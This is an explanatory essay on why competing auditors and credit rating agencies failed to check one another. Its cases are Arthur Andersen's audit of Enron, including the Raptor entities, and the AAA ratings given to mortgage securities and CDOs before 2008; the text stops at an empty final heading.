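# Auditors and credit rating agencies: why competing experts failed to check one another

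## What auditors and rating agencies certify, and who pays them

Auditors and credit rating agencies are private firms that judge other companies' finances for people who cannot easily do so themselves. An auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's accounts and signs an audit opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. A credit rating agency issues a credit rating, which grades how likely a borrower or a security (a tradable claim such as a bond) is to pay what it owes. Investors, banks, suppliers and pension funds rely on both, but the company being examined usually chooses the auditor or agency and pays the fee.

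A few large competitors dominate each industry. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, audit most large listed companies. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue the great majority of credit ratings.

### What an audit opinion means

A company's managers prepare its accounts and remain responsible for them. The auditor examines the accounts and reports to the shareholders and the board of directors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards for listed companies, prescribes most of the report's wording. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor who finds no serious fault gives an "unqualified", or clean, opinion that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, results and cash flows under the relevant accounting rules.

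"Material" means large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts, so small errors can remain. The auditor offers only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, and examines the evidence "on a test basis", which means by sampling.

Suppose a furniture maker reports a profit of $40 million and $200 million in unpaid customer bills. The auditor might ask a sample of customers to confirm what they owe, count the stock in some of the warehouses, and consider whether the managers have sensibly estimated how much will never be paid. If the figures pass these checks, the auditor signs a clean opinion. It would sign the same opinion if the company had lost $40 million and reported the loss correctly, because a failing company can still keep honest accounts. If the auditor has substantial doubt that the company can stay in business,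 it must add a paragraph saying so, but the opinion can still be clean.

The PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers the opinions an auditor gives when it cannot accept the accounts without reservation. In a qualified opinion the auditor accepts the accounts "except for" a stated matter. In an adverse opinion it rejects them, and in a disclaimer it declines to give an opinion. For most listed companies the auditor must also describe any "critical audit matters", which are material items that required especially difficult judgment. Readers therefore learn something about which decisions were hard, but the firm keeps the working papers that would let them follow those decisions.

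### What a credit rating means

Rating agencies use letter grades. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) defines AAA, the top grade, as "extremely strong capacity to meet financial commitments". The grades then run through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C down to D, for default. The agency can add a plus or a minus to grades from AA to CCC. Each step is called a notch, so A-minus is one notch below A and BBB-plus is two. Investors call debt rated BBB-minus or higher "investment grade" and debt rated BB-plus or lower "speculative", or junk.

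If the furniture maker sells a ten-year bond and S&P grades it BBB, S&P means that the company has adequate capacity to pay but that a bad economy could weaken it. S&P considers another company's AA bond less likely to default. The grades rank bonds without giving a percentage chance of default. They are also not advice to buy, since an AA bond can be a poor investment if its price is too high. The economist Lawrence White (2013) notes in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* that S&P grades the chance of default, while Moody's and Fitch also consider how much lenders would lose.

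By the agency's own figures, the ranking works well for ordinary companies. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) counted 145 corporate defaults in 2024, and all but one of the defaulters that were rated at the start of the year were speculative grade. S&P Global puts the average five-year default rate for AAA companies at 0.34 percent. The rate for AAA structured finance, i.e. securities that banks build out of pools of loans such as mortgages, is 3.49 percent, about ten times as high.

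An agency also takes much of its information on trust. S&P Global Ratings (2025) states in its current definitions that it "does not perform an audit" and accepts no duty to verify what it receives. Its analysts read published accounts and talk to managers. An auditor who misses a fraud is therefore likely to mislead the rating agency too, so an investor who relies on a clean audit opinion and a good rating may not have two independent checks.

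### Why the public does not check for itself

Auditing and credit rating each involve a company being judged, a firm that judges it, and a public that acts on the result. A borrower knows far more about its own prospects than a lender does, and weak borrowers have a strong incentive to appear sound. Large banks and insurers can employ their own analysts, but White points out that smaller institutions and most individuals lack the scale to do so.

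Suppose a thorough examination of the furniture maker costs $500,000 and its bond issue is worth $300 million. The examination would cost the bondholders together about 0.17 percent of what they have at stake, but a single holder with $20,000 in the bond would never pay for it alone. The holders could split the cost, but each would do better to let the others pay, because anyone can use the findings once they are out. Economists call this free-riding. Ordinary shareholders who wanted to arrange an audit would face a further obstacle, because they have no general right to inspect a company's ledgers.

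The company faces none of these difficulties. It has the records, it can pay the whole fee, and if it is sound, it wants investors to know. White describes credit assessment as a service that benefits both lenders and creditworthy borrowers. Charging the borrowers can therefore make sense. The weakest borrowers are the exception, because they would prefer that investors knew less.

The public also cannot judge how accurate auditors and rating agencies are. At a default rate of 0.34 percent, an investor with ten AAA corporate bonds will probably see none fail in five years, and would probably see none fail even if the agency had been half as careful. A fraud that an auditor overlooks may come to light years later, or never. A company choosing an auditor or agency can easily compare their fees and how accommodating they are, but investors have much less evidence for comparing their accuracy.

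### How rating agencies came to charge issuers

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors buying or holding the debt, an arrangement now called the investor-pays model. In 1909 John Moody published a manual that graded dozens of American railroad bonds. Poor's followed in 1916, and Standard Statistics (which later merged with Poor's to form S&P) and Fitch followed in the 1920s. All were publishers of business information. White regards their survival as a market test. Companies disclosed little before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to enforce disclosure in 1934, and investors paid for the manuals because they found them useful.

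In the late 1960s and early 1970s the agencies changed sides. Under the issuer-pays model, which still prevails, the seller of the debt chooses and pays the agency, and the agency gives the rating to the public free of charge. White remarks that no one has thoroughly explored the reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) lists four that others have put forward:

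- High-speed photocopiers let investors copy the manuals instead of buying them.
- The agencies realised that issuers needed ratings in order to sell bonds to regulated institutions. Since 1936 federal regulators had confined banks to investment-grade bonds, with the agencies' manuals as the original test, and state insurance regulators had followed with rules of their own.
- The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad frightened the bond market, and issuers became more willing to pay for proof of their soundness.
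- Banks began to turn pools of loans into securities, which needed ratings.

The dates help to sort out these explanations. Penn Central failed and the first modern mortgage-backed security appeared in 1970, but White quotes a 1968 New York Times story on S&P's decision to charge municipal issuers. The bankruptcy and the new securities therefore cannot have started the change, though they may have hastened it. Photocopying fits the timing better, and *SEC's Other Problem* (2002), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, treats it as the probable main cause. Yet photocopying explains only why the agencies needed new customers. The banking rules, by then three decades old, explain why the agencies turned to issuers, who could hardly sell to banks without a rating. The two explanations arguably work best together, although the evidence for each is circumstantial.

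The new model carried an obvious danger from the beginning, because an issuer could threaten to take its business to another agency unless it got the rating it wanted. In that 1968 story, the reporter asked Brenton Harries, an S&P vice president, whether fees from issuers might create a conflict of interest, and he said they would not. For a long time he seemed to be right. White found no noticeable incident of an agency giving in to an issuer in the 1980s and 1990s, and the agencies had a reputation for toughness.

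The investor-pays model survived at a few small agencies. The Congressional Research Service explains that these agencies generally work from public data and statistical models because issuers do not give them the private information and interviews that the large agencies get. By 2009, agencies paid mainly by issuers accounted for about 99 percent of outstanding ratings from SEC-registered agencies. The investor-pays model also creates a conflict of interest, since investors too may pressure an agency they pay, and S&P's guide adds that small investors cannot always afford a subscription.

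### How auditors came to compete on price

Auditors never sold their opinions to investors the way Moody's sold its manuals. In 1933 and 1934, the US Congress guaranteed demand for audits by requiring public companies to have an independent accountant audit their accounts. The auditor addresses its report to the shareholders and formally acts on their behalf, but the company pays the bill. In *The Enron Collapse and Auditor Independence*, published in January 2002, the lawyer Barton Aronson wrote that this arrangement creates a threat, because a client that dislikes its auditor's answer can dismiss the firm and hire another. He thought the threat was weaker than it sounds, because changing auditors is expensive and makes investors nervous, and few firms can handle the largest companies.

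For much of the twentieth century the profession also limited how accountants could compete for clients. According to *An Analysis of the Attitudes of Accountant and Businessmen Towards Advertising* (Correa, 2014), the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants forbade its members to advertise from 1922 until 1978. Another rule forbade competitive bidding, which the Institute said "is not in the public interest". On 1 June 1972 the Department of Justice (1972) sued the Institute, which then had about 74,000 members, for eliminating price competition among them. The Institute had already agreed to settle. Five weeks later, in *United States of America v. American Institute of Certified Public Accountants* (1972), a federal court declared the bidding rule void and ordered the Institute to delete it.

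The advertising ban lasted six years longer. In February 1978, as federal antitrust officials took an interest in the profession, the Institute's board urged members to vote for relaxing it. Arndt and Hanks (1978), in *Advertising — Yes/No*, surveyed 380 accountants in Indiana, of whom 189 sent usable answers. Nearly 70 percent opposed advertising by individual firms, and almost 88 percent opposed the advertising of fees. Support was lowest in the national and regional firms, at about 18 percent, against 30 percent in local ones, roughly as one would expect if the ban protected established firms. Another restriction ended in 1988, when members voted to allow commissions on non-audit work. The Los Angeles Times' *CPA Group Votes to End Ban on Fees for Financial Planning* reported that the Federal Trade Commission had threatened to sue.

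Price competition followed, but the GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the investigative arm of Congress, found that large companies generally did not change auditors over price. Their existing auditors kept fees low to retain them. After inflation, audit fees stayed flat or fell slightly between 1989 and the mid-1990s.

Meanwhile the firms were earning more from non-audit services, which are consulting, tax and other work that an audit firm sells to a company, often one that it also audits. Management consulting made up 11 percent of the largest firms' revenue on average in 1975 and 45 percent in 1998. By 2000, after some firms had begun to sell their consulting arms, the share was about 30 percent. These figures cover all clients, so they do not show how much a firm stood to lose by offending any one audit client. Still, the growth in consulting helps explain why the worry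 grew, since a firm that might give up an audit fee on principle might hesitate if it would also lose a larger consulting contract.

Doron (2023), in *Could Accounting Have Saved Itself from the Antitrust Laws?*, reports that people often blame the antitrust cases for an atmosphere in which growth and profit came before audit quality. In government records and the Institute's archives, he found that officials understood auditing poorly and that the Institute was reluctant to explain it. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but clients' growing demand for computer systems and advice over the same decades may also have contributed. A congressional study had also warned about consulting in the late 1970s, when it was still a small part of the business.

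### Why competitors did not correct the errors

Few people outside finance thought much about what auditors and rating agencies certify, or who pays them, until the energy company Enron went bankrupt in late 2001. The audit firm Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's accounts, and the three big rating agencies had kept its bonds at investment grade until five days before the bankruptcy. In the years that followed, the agencies gave AAA grades to many mortgage securities that they later cut, often to below investment grade.

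In both episodes, other firms had the skill to find the mistakes and apparently stood to gain from finding them. A rating agency that warned early that a AAA rating was undeserved could have won over investors who had lost faith in its rivals. Audit firms had less opportunity, because they do not see a company's books until the company appoints them, whereas an agency can rate a bond from public information whether or not the issuer asks. Published accounts do sometimes contain signs of trouble that a trained accountant would recognise, though.

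Auditors and rating agencies seldom exposed their rivals' errors, even though each firm could gain by doing so. There may have been too few firms, the wrong people may have been paying them, or regulation may have guaranteed demand for their work however poor it was. They may also have sincerely made the same mistake. Why they failed to check one another now matters beyond finance, because some people hope that competing providers of artificial intelligence would do so, and auditors and rating agencies have a long record of competing to sell judgments that their users cannot easily verify.

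## Arthur Andersen and the audit of Enron

Enron was a Houston energy company that had moved from running pipelines to trading contracts for gas and electricity. It was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest audit firms in the world.

Enron's traders needed credit every day, and the company could borrow cheaply only while the rating agencies rated its debt investment grade. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron's managers therefore worked to show smooth profits and low debt. By October 2000 they had put about $27 billion of the company's $60 billion in assets into affiliates that did not appear on its balance sheet.

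Four off-book entities known as the Raptors did the most to inflate Enron's profits. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) reconstructed how they worked for Enron's board in *Report of Investigation*. Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee, which reviewed the Raptors, so he left the judgments about the board to Powers and Troubh.

### How the first Raptor worked

Enron owned stakes in other companies, many of them young technology firms. It revalued these stakes every quarter, counting a rise as profit and a fall as loss. By late 1999 they had risen a great deal, and Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, wanted to protect the gains. Companies normally do this with a hedge, in which they pay an outsider to bear any future loss. Enron's stakes were too large and too hard to sell for this to be practical, so Enron created its own partner for the hedge.

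Accounting rules let a company treat such a partner, called a special purpose entity, as an outsider on two conditions. An independent owner had to control it, and that owner had to invest at least 3 percent of its assets and keep the money at risk. Enron set up the first Raptor as follows:

1. In April 2000 Enron formed an entity called Talon. LJM2, a partnership that Enron's own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed, invested $30 million as the independent owner.
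2. Enron supplied nearly everything else, mainly its own shares and contracts for its shares, with a market value of about $537 million. Talon could not sell them for three years, so Enron priced them about 35 percent lower. It counted that $187 million discount and LJM2's $30 million as Talon's capacity to absorb losses.
3. Enron paid Talon $41 million for the right to sell it Enron shares at $57.50, when they were trading at $68. In effect Enron was betting against its own stock. The two sides settled the option early, and Talon paid LJM2 $41 million. LJM2 now had its money back with a large profit, although on paper its $30 million was still at risk.
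4. Talon then promised to pay Enron for any fall in the value of certain investments, in return for any gain.

If one of those investments fell by $50 million, Talon owed Enron $50 million. Enron reported the claim as income, which cancelled the loss. But Talon could pay only with the Enron shares that Enron had given it, so Enron was in effect "hedging risk with itself," as Powers and colleagues put it.

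Enron and Fastow also backdated the contracts. They agreed on many of them in mid-September 2000 but dated them all 3 August, the day shares in one of the companies, Avici Systems, peaked at $162.50. By mid-September Avici was trading at about $95. The earlier date let Enron cancel nearly $75 million of losses that had already happened.

Powers and colleagues calculated what Enron's pre-tax profits would have been without the four Raptors. The figures are in millions of dollars and leave out the cost of closing the Raptors in the final quarter.

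| Quarter | Reported | Without the Raptors |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2000 | 364 | 295 |
| Fourth quarter 2000 | 286 | –176 |
| First quarter 2001 | 536 | 281 |
| Second quarter 2001 | 530 | 490 |
| Third quarter 2001 | –210 | –461 |
| Total | 1,506 | 429 |

The scheme worked only while Enron's share price held up. In late 2000 the investments kept losing value, Enron's shares didn't rise enough to cover the losses, and Talon soon owed more than it could pay. Enron should have recorded the shortfall as a loss. Instead its accountants, working with Andersen, had the stronger Raptors guarantee the weaker ones for 45 days, which let Enron avoid recording the loss before the year ended. By the end of March 2001 the shortfall had reached $504 million. Enron promised the Raptors more of its own shares and recorded a loss of only $36.6 million.

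### What Andersen approved and what it earned

Andersen's accountants helped design the Raptors and then audited the results. Powers and colleagues found that the accountants had advised Enron at every step and could understand all the critical features. Enron counted $828 million in IOUs from the Raptors as shareholders' equity, as though it had received the money, and Enron's accountants said that Andersen had approved this. Andersen billed about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors.

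The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that in 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work, a total of roughly $1 million a week. The other work included internal auditing, in which a company's own employees usually check its controls. An Andersen auditor who rejected the Raptors would have had to tell Enron that Andersen's own advice was wrong.

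Andersen knew that the Enron account was dangerous. In 1999 and 2000 it put Enron in its "maximum" risk category, and on 5 February 2001 fourteen senior partners met to decide whether to keep the client. According to an e-mail that Michael Jones, a partner, sent the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the sums that Enron kept off its balance sheet and its reliance on deals to meet its targets. The partners decided to keep Enron, reasoning that Andersen had the right people and procedures to manage the risk.

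The partners also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, as Fox News (2015) reported. CNN Money (2002) called this sum "a primary consideration" in the decision to keep Enron as a client, but that is probably an overstatement. In Jones's e-mail, the figure comes up when the partners discuss whether such large fees would make Andersen look dependent on Enron, and they conclude that the kind of work matters more than the size of the fees. The e-mail does not show that they kept the client for the money, though they were almost certainly aware of how much was at stake. A week later, an Andersen partner told Enron's audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, that the firm had reviewed the company's disclosures and would approve its financial statements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

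Carl Bass was an Andersen partner in the firm's Professional Standards Group, a panel of specialists that advised audit teams on difficult questions. He objected to several of Enron's accounting treatments, but the Houston team overruled him. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Andersen removed him from his Enron oversight role in March 2001 at Enron's request. Enron's directors said nobody had told them. Enron could thus remove a critic without the expense and publicity of changing auditors.

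Bass may not have been the only dissenter. In December 2000 the Houston team noted in its files that it had consulted two partners in Chicago about the 45-day guarantee. Powers and colleagues found an amended version of the note, dated 12 October 2001, which records that the partners had said the guarantee was not permissible. If the amended version is right, Andersen's own experts recognised the error at the time.

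Enron decided what each adviser saw, so other firms saw only parts of the scheme. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), a rival of Andersen's, gave Enron an opinion supporting the 35 percent discount on the shares in Talon. Enron later protected Talon against a fall in the price of those shares, which undercut the reason for the discount. When Enron wanted a similar opinion for the March 2001 rescue, it approached investment banks but could not get one it considered suitable, so it relied on its own estimate. No director asked for a second opinion on the accounting. A rival with access to the whole scheme might well have objected.

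### Andersen's defence

The Powers committee concluded that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities". CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quoted both this finding and the firm's angry reply. Andersen (2002) called the investigation a "self-review" meant to protect Enron's directors, and blamed the collapse on bad business decisions. The "self-review" complaint has some merit, since the board had chosen its own investigators. The investigators also lacked Andersen's side of the story. They said Andersen would not let them interview its staff, while Andersen's spokesman said the investigators had rebuffed the firm's offers of information.

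Andersen could also point out that it had warned the board. From 1999 to 2001, it told the audit committee once or twice a year that Enron's accounting carried high risks. David Duncan, who led the audit, wrote in his notes for a February 1999 meeting that many of the practices "push limits". A colleague confirmed through his lawyer that Duncan had told the committee this. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, did not remember those words and testified that Andersen had usually expressed comfort. The two accounts are compatible, because Duncan also wrote in those notes that Andersen was "on board" with all of the practices.

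The firm's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco, an earlier off-book partnership. That may excuse Andersen's mistake over Chewco, but it is a weak defence for the Raptors, which Andersen's accountants had helped build.

Berardino's best argument, which he made on television, was that Enron brought in "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees", as CFO reported. He was right, since Enron's $52 million was about half a percent of the $10 billion he gave as the firm's size. A firm would be foolish to risk its reputation for so little. But Enron must have mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran the audit and overruled Bass than to the firm as a whole.

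### The shredding, the conviction and the reversal

In August 2001 accountants at Andersen and Enron realised that the entries for the Raptors' IOUs were wrong. Enron closed the Raptors in September. On 16 October it announced a charge of $544 million after tax and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, of which $1 billion corrected the error. The day before, Duncan had written in a memo that he had warned Enron that investors might misunderstand its news release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Memo Cites Objections*. The formal restatement followed on 8 November and mostly concerned other partnerships, including Chewco. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Exec Warned Auditors on Practices* reported that Enron said it had overstated its earnings by $586 million over four years.

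Andersen's staff were by then destroying documents. The firm's policy was to keep formal audit papers for six years and purge most other material, unless someone threatened litigation. On 12 October Nancy Temple, a lawyer at the firm, e-mailed the Enron team to remind them of the policy. A source told CNN Money (2002) that Duncan had read the e-mail as a signal to destroy everything except the basic papers. On 23 October, after learning that the SEC was making inquiries, Duncan called an urgent meeting about complying with the policy.

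Employees kept shredding paper and deleting files until at least 9 November, when Temple told them to stop. The SEC had already sent Andersen a subpoena. At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002), the chairman, James Greenwood, said investigators had not found a single employee who objected. He also credited Andersen with disclosing the destruction voluntarily.

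Andersen fired Duncan in January 2002. The firm's indictment, listed among the course readings in *Enron* (Baird and Picker 2002), is dated 7 March, and prosecutors released it a week later. Many clients left. On 15 June a jury in Houston convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by corruptly persuading its employees to destroy or alter documents. Jurors later told reporters that the shredding had mattered less to them than an e-mail in which Temple suggested changes to Duncan's memo about the news release. Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, and its fall reduced the number of large audit firms from five to four.

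In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had set too low a bar for guilt. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully, and had not required them to connect the destruction of documents to any particular official proceeding. The Court did not declare the firm innocent, but the government never retried it. Critics of the prosecution can fairly say that the state destroyed a firm, and the jobs of thousands of employees who had never done work for Enron, on a charge that did not hold up on appeal. But some clients had begun to leave before the indictment, and others might have left without it.

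The criminal case was about the destruction of documents, so neither the verdict nor the reversal decided whether Andersen had audited Enron honestly. The SEC later accused Duncan of being reckless in not knowing that the audit reports he signed for 1998 to 2000 were false. According to Accounting Today, he settled without admitting or denying the accusation and accepted a permanent suspension from practising before the SEC.

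### Whether Andersen was worse than its rivals

Andersen's record gives some support to the view that it was simply a bad firm, in which case the Enron audit reveals little about auditing in general. In June 2001 the firm paid a $7 million penalty to settle SEC charges over false audit reports for Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. It also audited WorldCom, a telephone company whose even larger fraud came to light in 2002.

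Andersen's rivals also had failures in the same years. KPMG audited Xerox, which according to the SEC inflated its pre-tax earnings by about $1.5 billion between 1997 and 2000, largely by recording revenue from leased copiers too early. The SEC alleged that KPMG replaced its lead partner on the audit after Xerox complained about him, much as Andersen had removed Bass. KPMG paid about $22 million to settle in 2005, without admitting or denying the charges.

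Ernst & Young, now EY, audited HealthSouth, a hospital company that invented more than $2.5 billion of profit between 1996 and 2002. HealthSouth's staff deceived the auditors, for instance by keeping many false entries below $5,000 because they knew the auditors did not examine smaller items. Ernst & Young may have been careless or unlucky, but it had not helped to design the fraud, so Xerox is a closer parallel to Enron.

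A few scandals cannot show which firm was worst, because each firm had hundreds of large clients. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey, 2004) compared how often each large firm's clients had to restate their accounts, using about 1,000 large companies from 1997 to 2001 and allowing for size, region, industry and year. Andersen's clients did not restate significantly more often than those of its rivals. The measure is crude, since it counts a modest correction the same as one on Enron's scale and misses every error that nobody discovered. Still, it is better evidence than a list of famous cases, and it suggests that Andersen, which worked under much the same pressures as other firms, was a fairly ordinary large firm.

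### Whether consulting fees bought leniency

Many people suspected that the $27 million had made Andersen lenient. Congress acted on this suspicion in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Researchers had only just begun to test whether consulting fees made auditors lenient. In February 2001 the SEC had started requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors, and two teams using the new figures reached opposite results.

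In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson examined about 3,000 companies for signs that managers had adjusted their profits. One sign was a profit that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts. Another was large "discretionary accruals", the part of profit that comes from accounting estimates and is not explained by a statistical model of the company's business. Both signs were more common where non-audit fees were higher and less common where audit fees were higher, as one would expect if consulting made auditors more lenient.

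Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, examined whether the auditors of more than 1,100 financially distressed companies had warned of substantial doubt that the companies could survive. Clients dislike these warnings, so a compromised auditor should give fewer of them. They found no significant link between the warnings and either non-audit fees or total fees. They suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations more than the loss of a client.

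Both results could be true. An auditor who omits a warning shortly before a bankruptcy is an obvious target for a lawsuit, whereas a generous estimate of next year's bad debts may never be noticed. Leniency would then show up in the estimates, as it did at Enron, whose troubles lay in how it valued and classified things. But the evidence from estimates is less reliable than the evidence from warnings, because companies that buy a lot of consulting are often growing or reorganising, which can produce unusual accruals without any misconduct. When Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew adjusted the accruals for each company's performance in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003), they found no systematic link to the fees.

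In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz studied restatements, in which companies admit errors in their earlier accounts. Companies that bought internal auditing or computer systems from their auditors were not significantly more likely to restate. Those that bought tax services were less likely to restate, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. Only a category of unspecified other services was associated with more restatements.

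On balance, these studies do not show that consulting fees generally made auditors more lenient. They cannot rule it out at Enron, where Andersen was reviewing its own designs, and the size of a fee does not measure that problem. Even without consulting work, Andersen would have had a motive for leniency, because losing Enron would have meant losing the $25 million audit fee.

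## The rating of mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis

Moody's, S&P and Fitch lost little business over Enron. Their combined revenue doubled from about $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from rating complex securities, mainly those built from home loans. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how Moody's and S&P rated these securities. It is often called the Levin-Coburn report, after the senators who led the inquiry. Their staff reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents from the two agencies.

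### How risky loans became AAA securities

A bank bundled mortgages into a pool and sold investors securities that entitled them to the borrowers' payments. Many of the loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers had poor credit histories. The bank divided the claims on the pool into layers called tranches. Holders of the top, or senior, tranche were paid first. Losses fell on the lowest tranche first, so investors in the lower tranches earned more interest.

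In a simplified example, a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 5 percent chance of defaulting within the year, and a loan in default repays nothing. The lower tranches absorb the losses from the first 20 defaults, so the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans default.

If the loans default independently, about five in the pool will usually default, and the chance that more than 20 will is about one in 50 million. The loans are risky, but four-fifths of the pool looks safer than almost any company's bonds.

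Mortgages do not default independently, because a fall in house prices hurts many borrowers at once. Suppose that 2 percent of the loans default in nine years out of ten, and 32 percent default in the other year. The average is still 5 percent (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32), but the senior tranche almost certainly loses money in the bad year, so its chance of a loss in any given year is about one in ten. An agency that knew the average default rate exactly could still misjudge the senior tranche's risk by a factor of about five million, and several good years in a row would not reveal the mistake.

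Banks also took lower tranches, with ratings such as BBB, from many pools and combined them into a new pool called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). They divided the CDO into tranches too, and most of it received a AAA rating.

A CDO depends even more heavily on the assumption of independence. It might hold the middle tranches of 100 pools like the one above, each absorbing the eleventh to the twentieth default in its pool. If all the loans default independently, each middle tranche has only about a 1 percent chance of losing anything, and a senior CDO tranche that can survive the failure of 20 of them seems practically invulnerable. If one bad year hits the whole country, nearly every middle tranche loses everything, and so does the CDO's senior tranche, while the senior tranches of the original pools lose only about 15 percent.

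S&P's analysts rated CDOs by running 100,000 simulations, using an assumed correlation between defaults on the assets. Richard Gugliada, the former head of S&P's CDO group, told the subcommittee that S&P had set this correlation at 30 out of 100 for corporate bonds and 40 for mortgage securities, and that the mortgage figure should have been 80 or 90. Neither S&P nor Moody's re-examined the mortgage securities inside a CDO. Their analysts entered the securities' existing ratings into the CDO model, so any error in those ratings carried over into the CDO's rating.

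### How a bank obtained a rating

The bank sent the agency a spreadsheet describing each loan, along with the tranches it proposed to sell. An analyst ran the loans through the agency's model, which estimated how large a cushion the senior tranche needed. If the cushion was 30 percent, the other 70 percent of the pool could be rated AAA. Analyst and banker often negotiated over the details. A committee at the agency then voted, and the agency published the rating if the bank accepted it. The process typically took several weeks.

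Neither Moody's nor S&P made sure that anyone had checked the loan data, and S&P did not adjust for a lender's reputation. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) describes a pool that Goldman Sachs assembled in January 2007 from loans by Fremont, a lender whose loans had some of the highest delinquency rates in the industry. An S&P analyst asked two senior colleagues whether Fremont's loans needed special care. One replied that S&P treated them no differently, and the other told the analyst to go ahead. Moody's and S&P gave five of the tranches AAA ratings that spring, but all five were rated junk by 2010.

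A bank had more control over the rating of a mortgage security than a company had over the rating of an ordinary bond. A company can do little about its finances in the weeks before a sale, whereas a bank could swap loans or resize tranches until the security qualified for the rating the bank wanted. An early version of Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009) explains that the agencies gave banks their CDO software for free, so bankers often knew the likely rating before they asked for one.

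Griffin and Tang also report that a bank that disagreed with an agency over a CDO could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. For mortgage pools, *Testimony of Sean J. Egan* (2008) lists the terms of a settlement with New York's attorney general, under which the agencies would in future collect a fee whether or not the bank chose their rating. Evidently, they had often gone unpaid when a bank turned them down.

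S&P generally charged between $40,000 and $135,000 to rate a mortgage pool and up to $750,000 for a CDO. No single fee mattered much to a company of its size, but the same investment banks kept returning with new deals. Darcy (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis*, argues that relying on so few customers may have made the conflict of interest worse than it was for corporate bonds. In August 2006, when a Morgan Stanley banker pressed an S&P manager for an exception, the manager objected, but he also reminded the banker of favours he had done in the past and named nine people who found him helpful.

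### The contest for market share

Former Moody's analysts told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the firm had been academic and conservative until about 2000. They blamed the change on Brian Clarkson, who ran the group that rated loan pools and later became the firm's president. Richard Michalek, an analyst with a reputation for making too many comments on deal documents, testified that Clarkson had asked him to justify keeping his job.

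Michalek also said that Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and later Goldman Sachs had asked Moody's to take him off their deals, and his supervisor confirmed it. Yuri Yoshizawa, a senior manager, admitted removing analysts after banks complained, but said she did so to protect the analysts from abuse. Whatever her reason, the banks got rid of analysts they disliked, much as Enron had with Carl Bass at Andersen.

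Managers at both agencies tracked market share closely, and their e-mails show what happened when one agency was stricter than another:

- In December 2003 Clarkson reported that Moody's share of the ratings on commercial mortgage securities had fallen from 84 to 75 percent, mainly because a competitor had eased its standards.
- In 2004 S&P lost a large Mizuho deal to Moody's because it had asked for at least 10 percent more protection against losses. An employee wrote that S&P needed to "address this now in preparation for the future deals."
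- In August 2004 S&P managers planned a meeting about changing their standards for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals."
- In 2006 a UBS banker warned S&P that its new method could put its ratings five notches below those of Moody's, and that UBS might then use only Moody's and Fitch. An S&P manager assured a colleague that the firm had not meant to lose a significant number of deals.
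- In February 2007 a Chase banker complained that Moody's was about to rate a deal three notches below another agency. A Moody's manager replied that a colleague was looking into changes of method that should help.

Each agency thus had a good idea of where its rivals were more lenient. In these exchanges, though, the staff mostly discussed how to avoid losing the next deal rather than whether to warn investors. The agencies did not always give in to this pressure. S&P lost the Mizuho deal because it kept to its standard. When Merrill Lynch linked a higher fee to "some middle ground" on the ratings in June 2007, Moody's answered that its analysis should be independent of the fee.

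S&P's work on Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, a UBS deal, was less independent. In late March 2007 an analyst complained that the UBS banker had refused three times to model the deal by S&P's criteria. A senior director saw no reason to put up with this and added, "Deals likely not to perform." The analysts kept working on the deal. When one tranche narrowly failed the test for a BBB rating, they found an error in their own modelling that had counted against the deal, corrected it, and passed the tranche. The correction may have been right, but nobody seems to have searched as hard for errors in the bank's favour. On 10 April S&P rated the top three tranches AAA, and Moody's gave similar ratings. Within about a year the CDO was in liquidation.

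### Old models and overworked analysts

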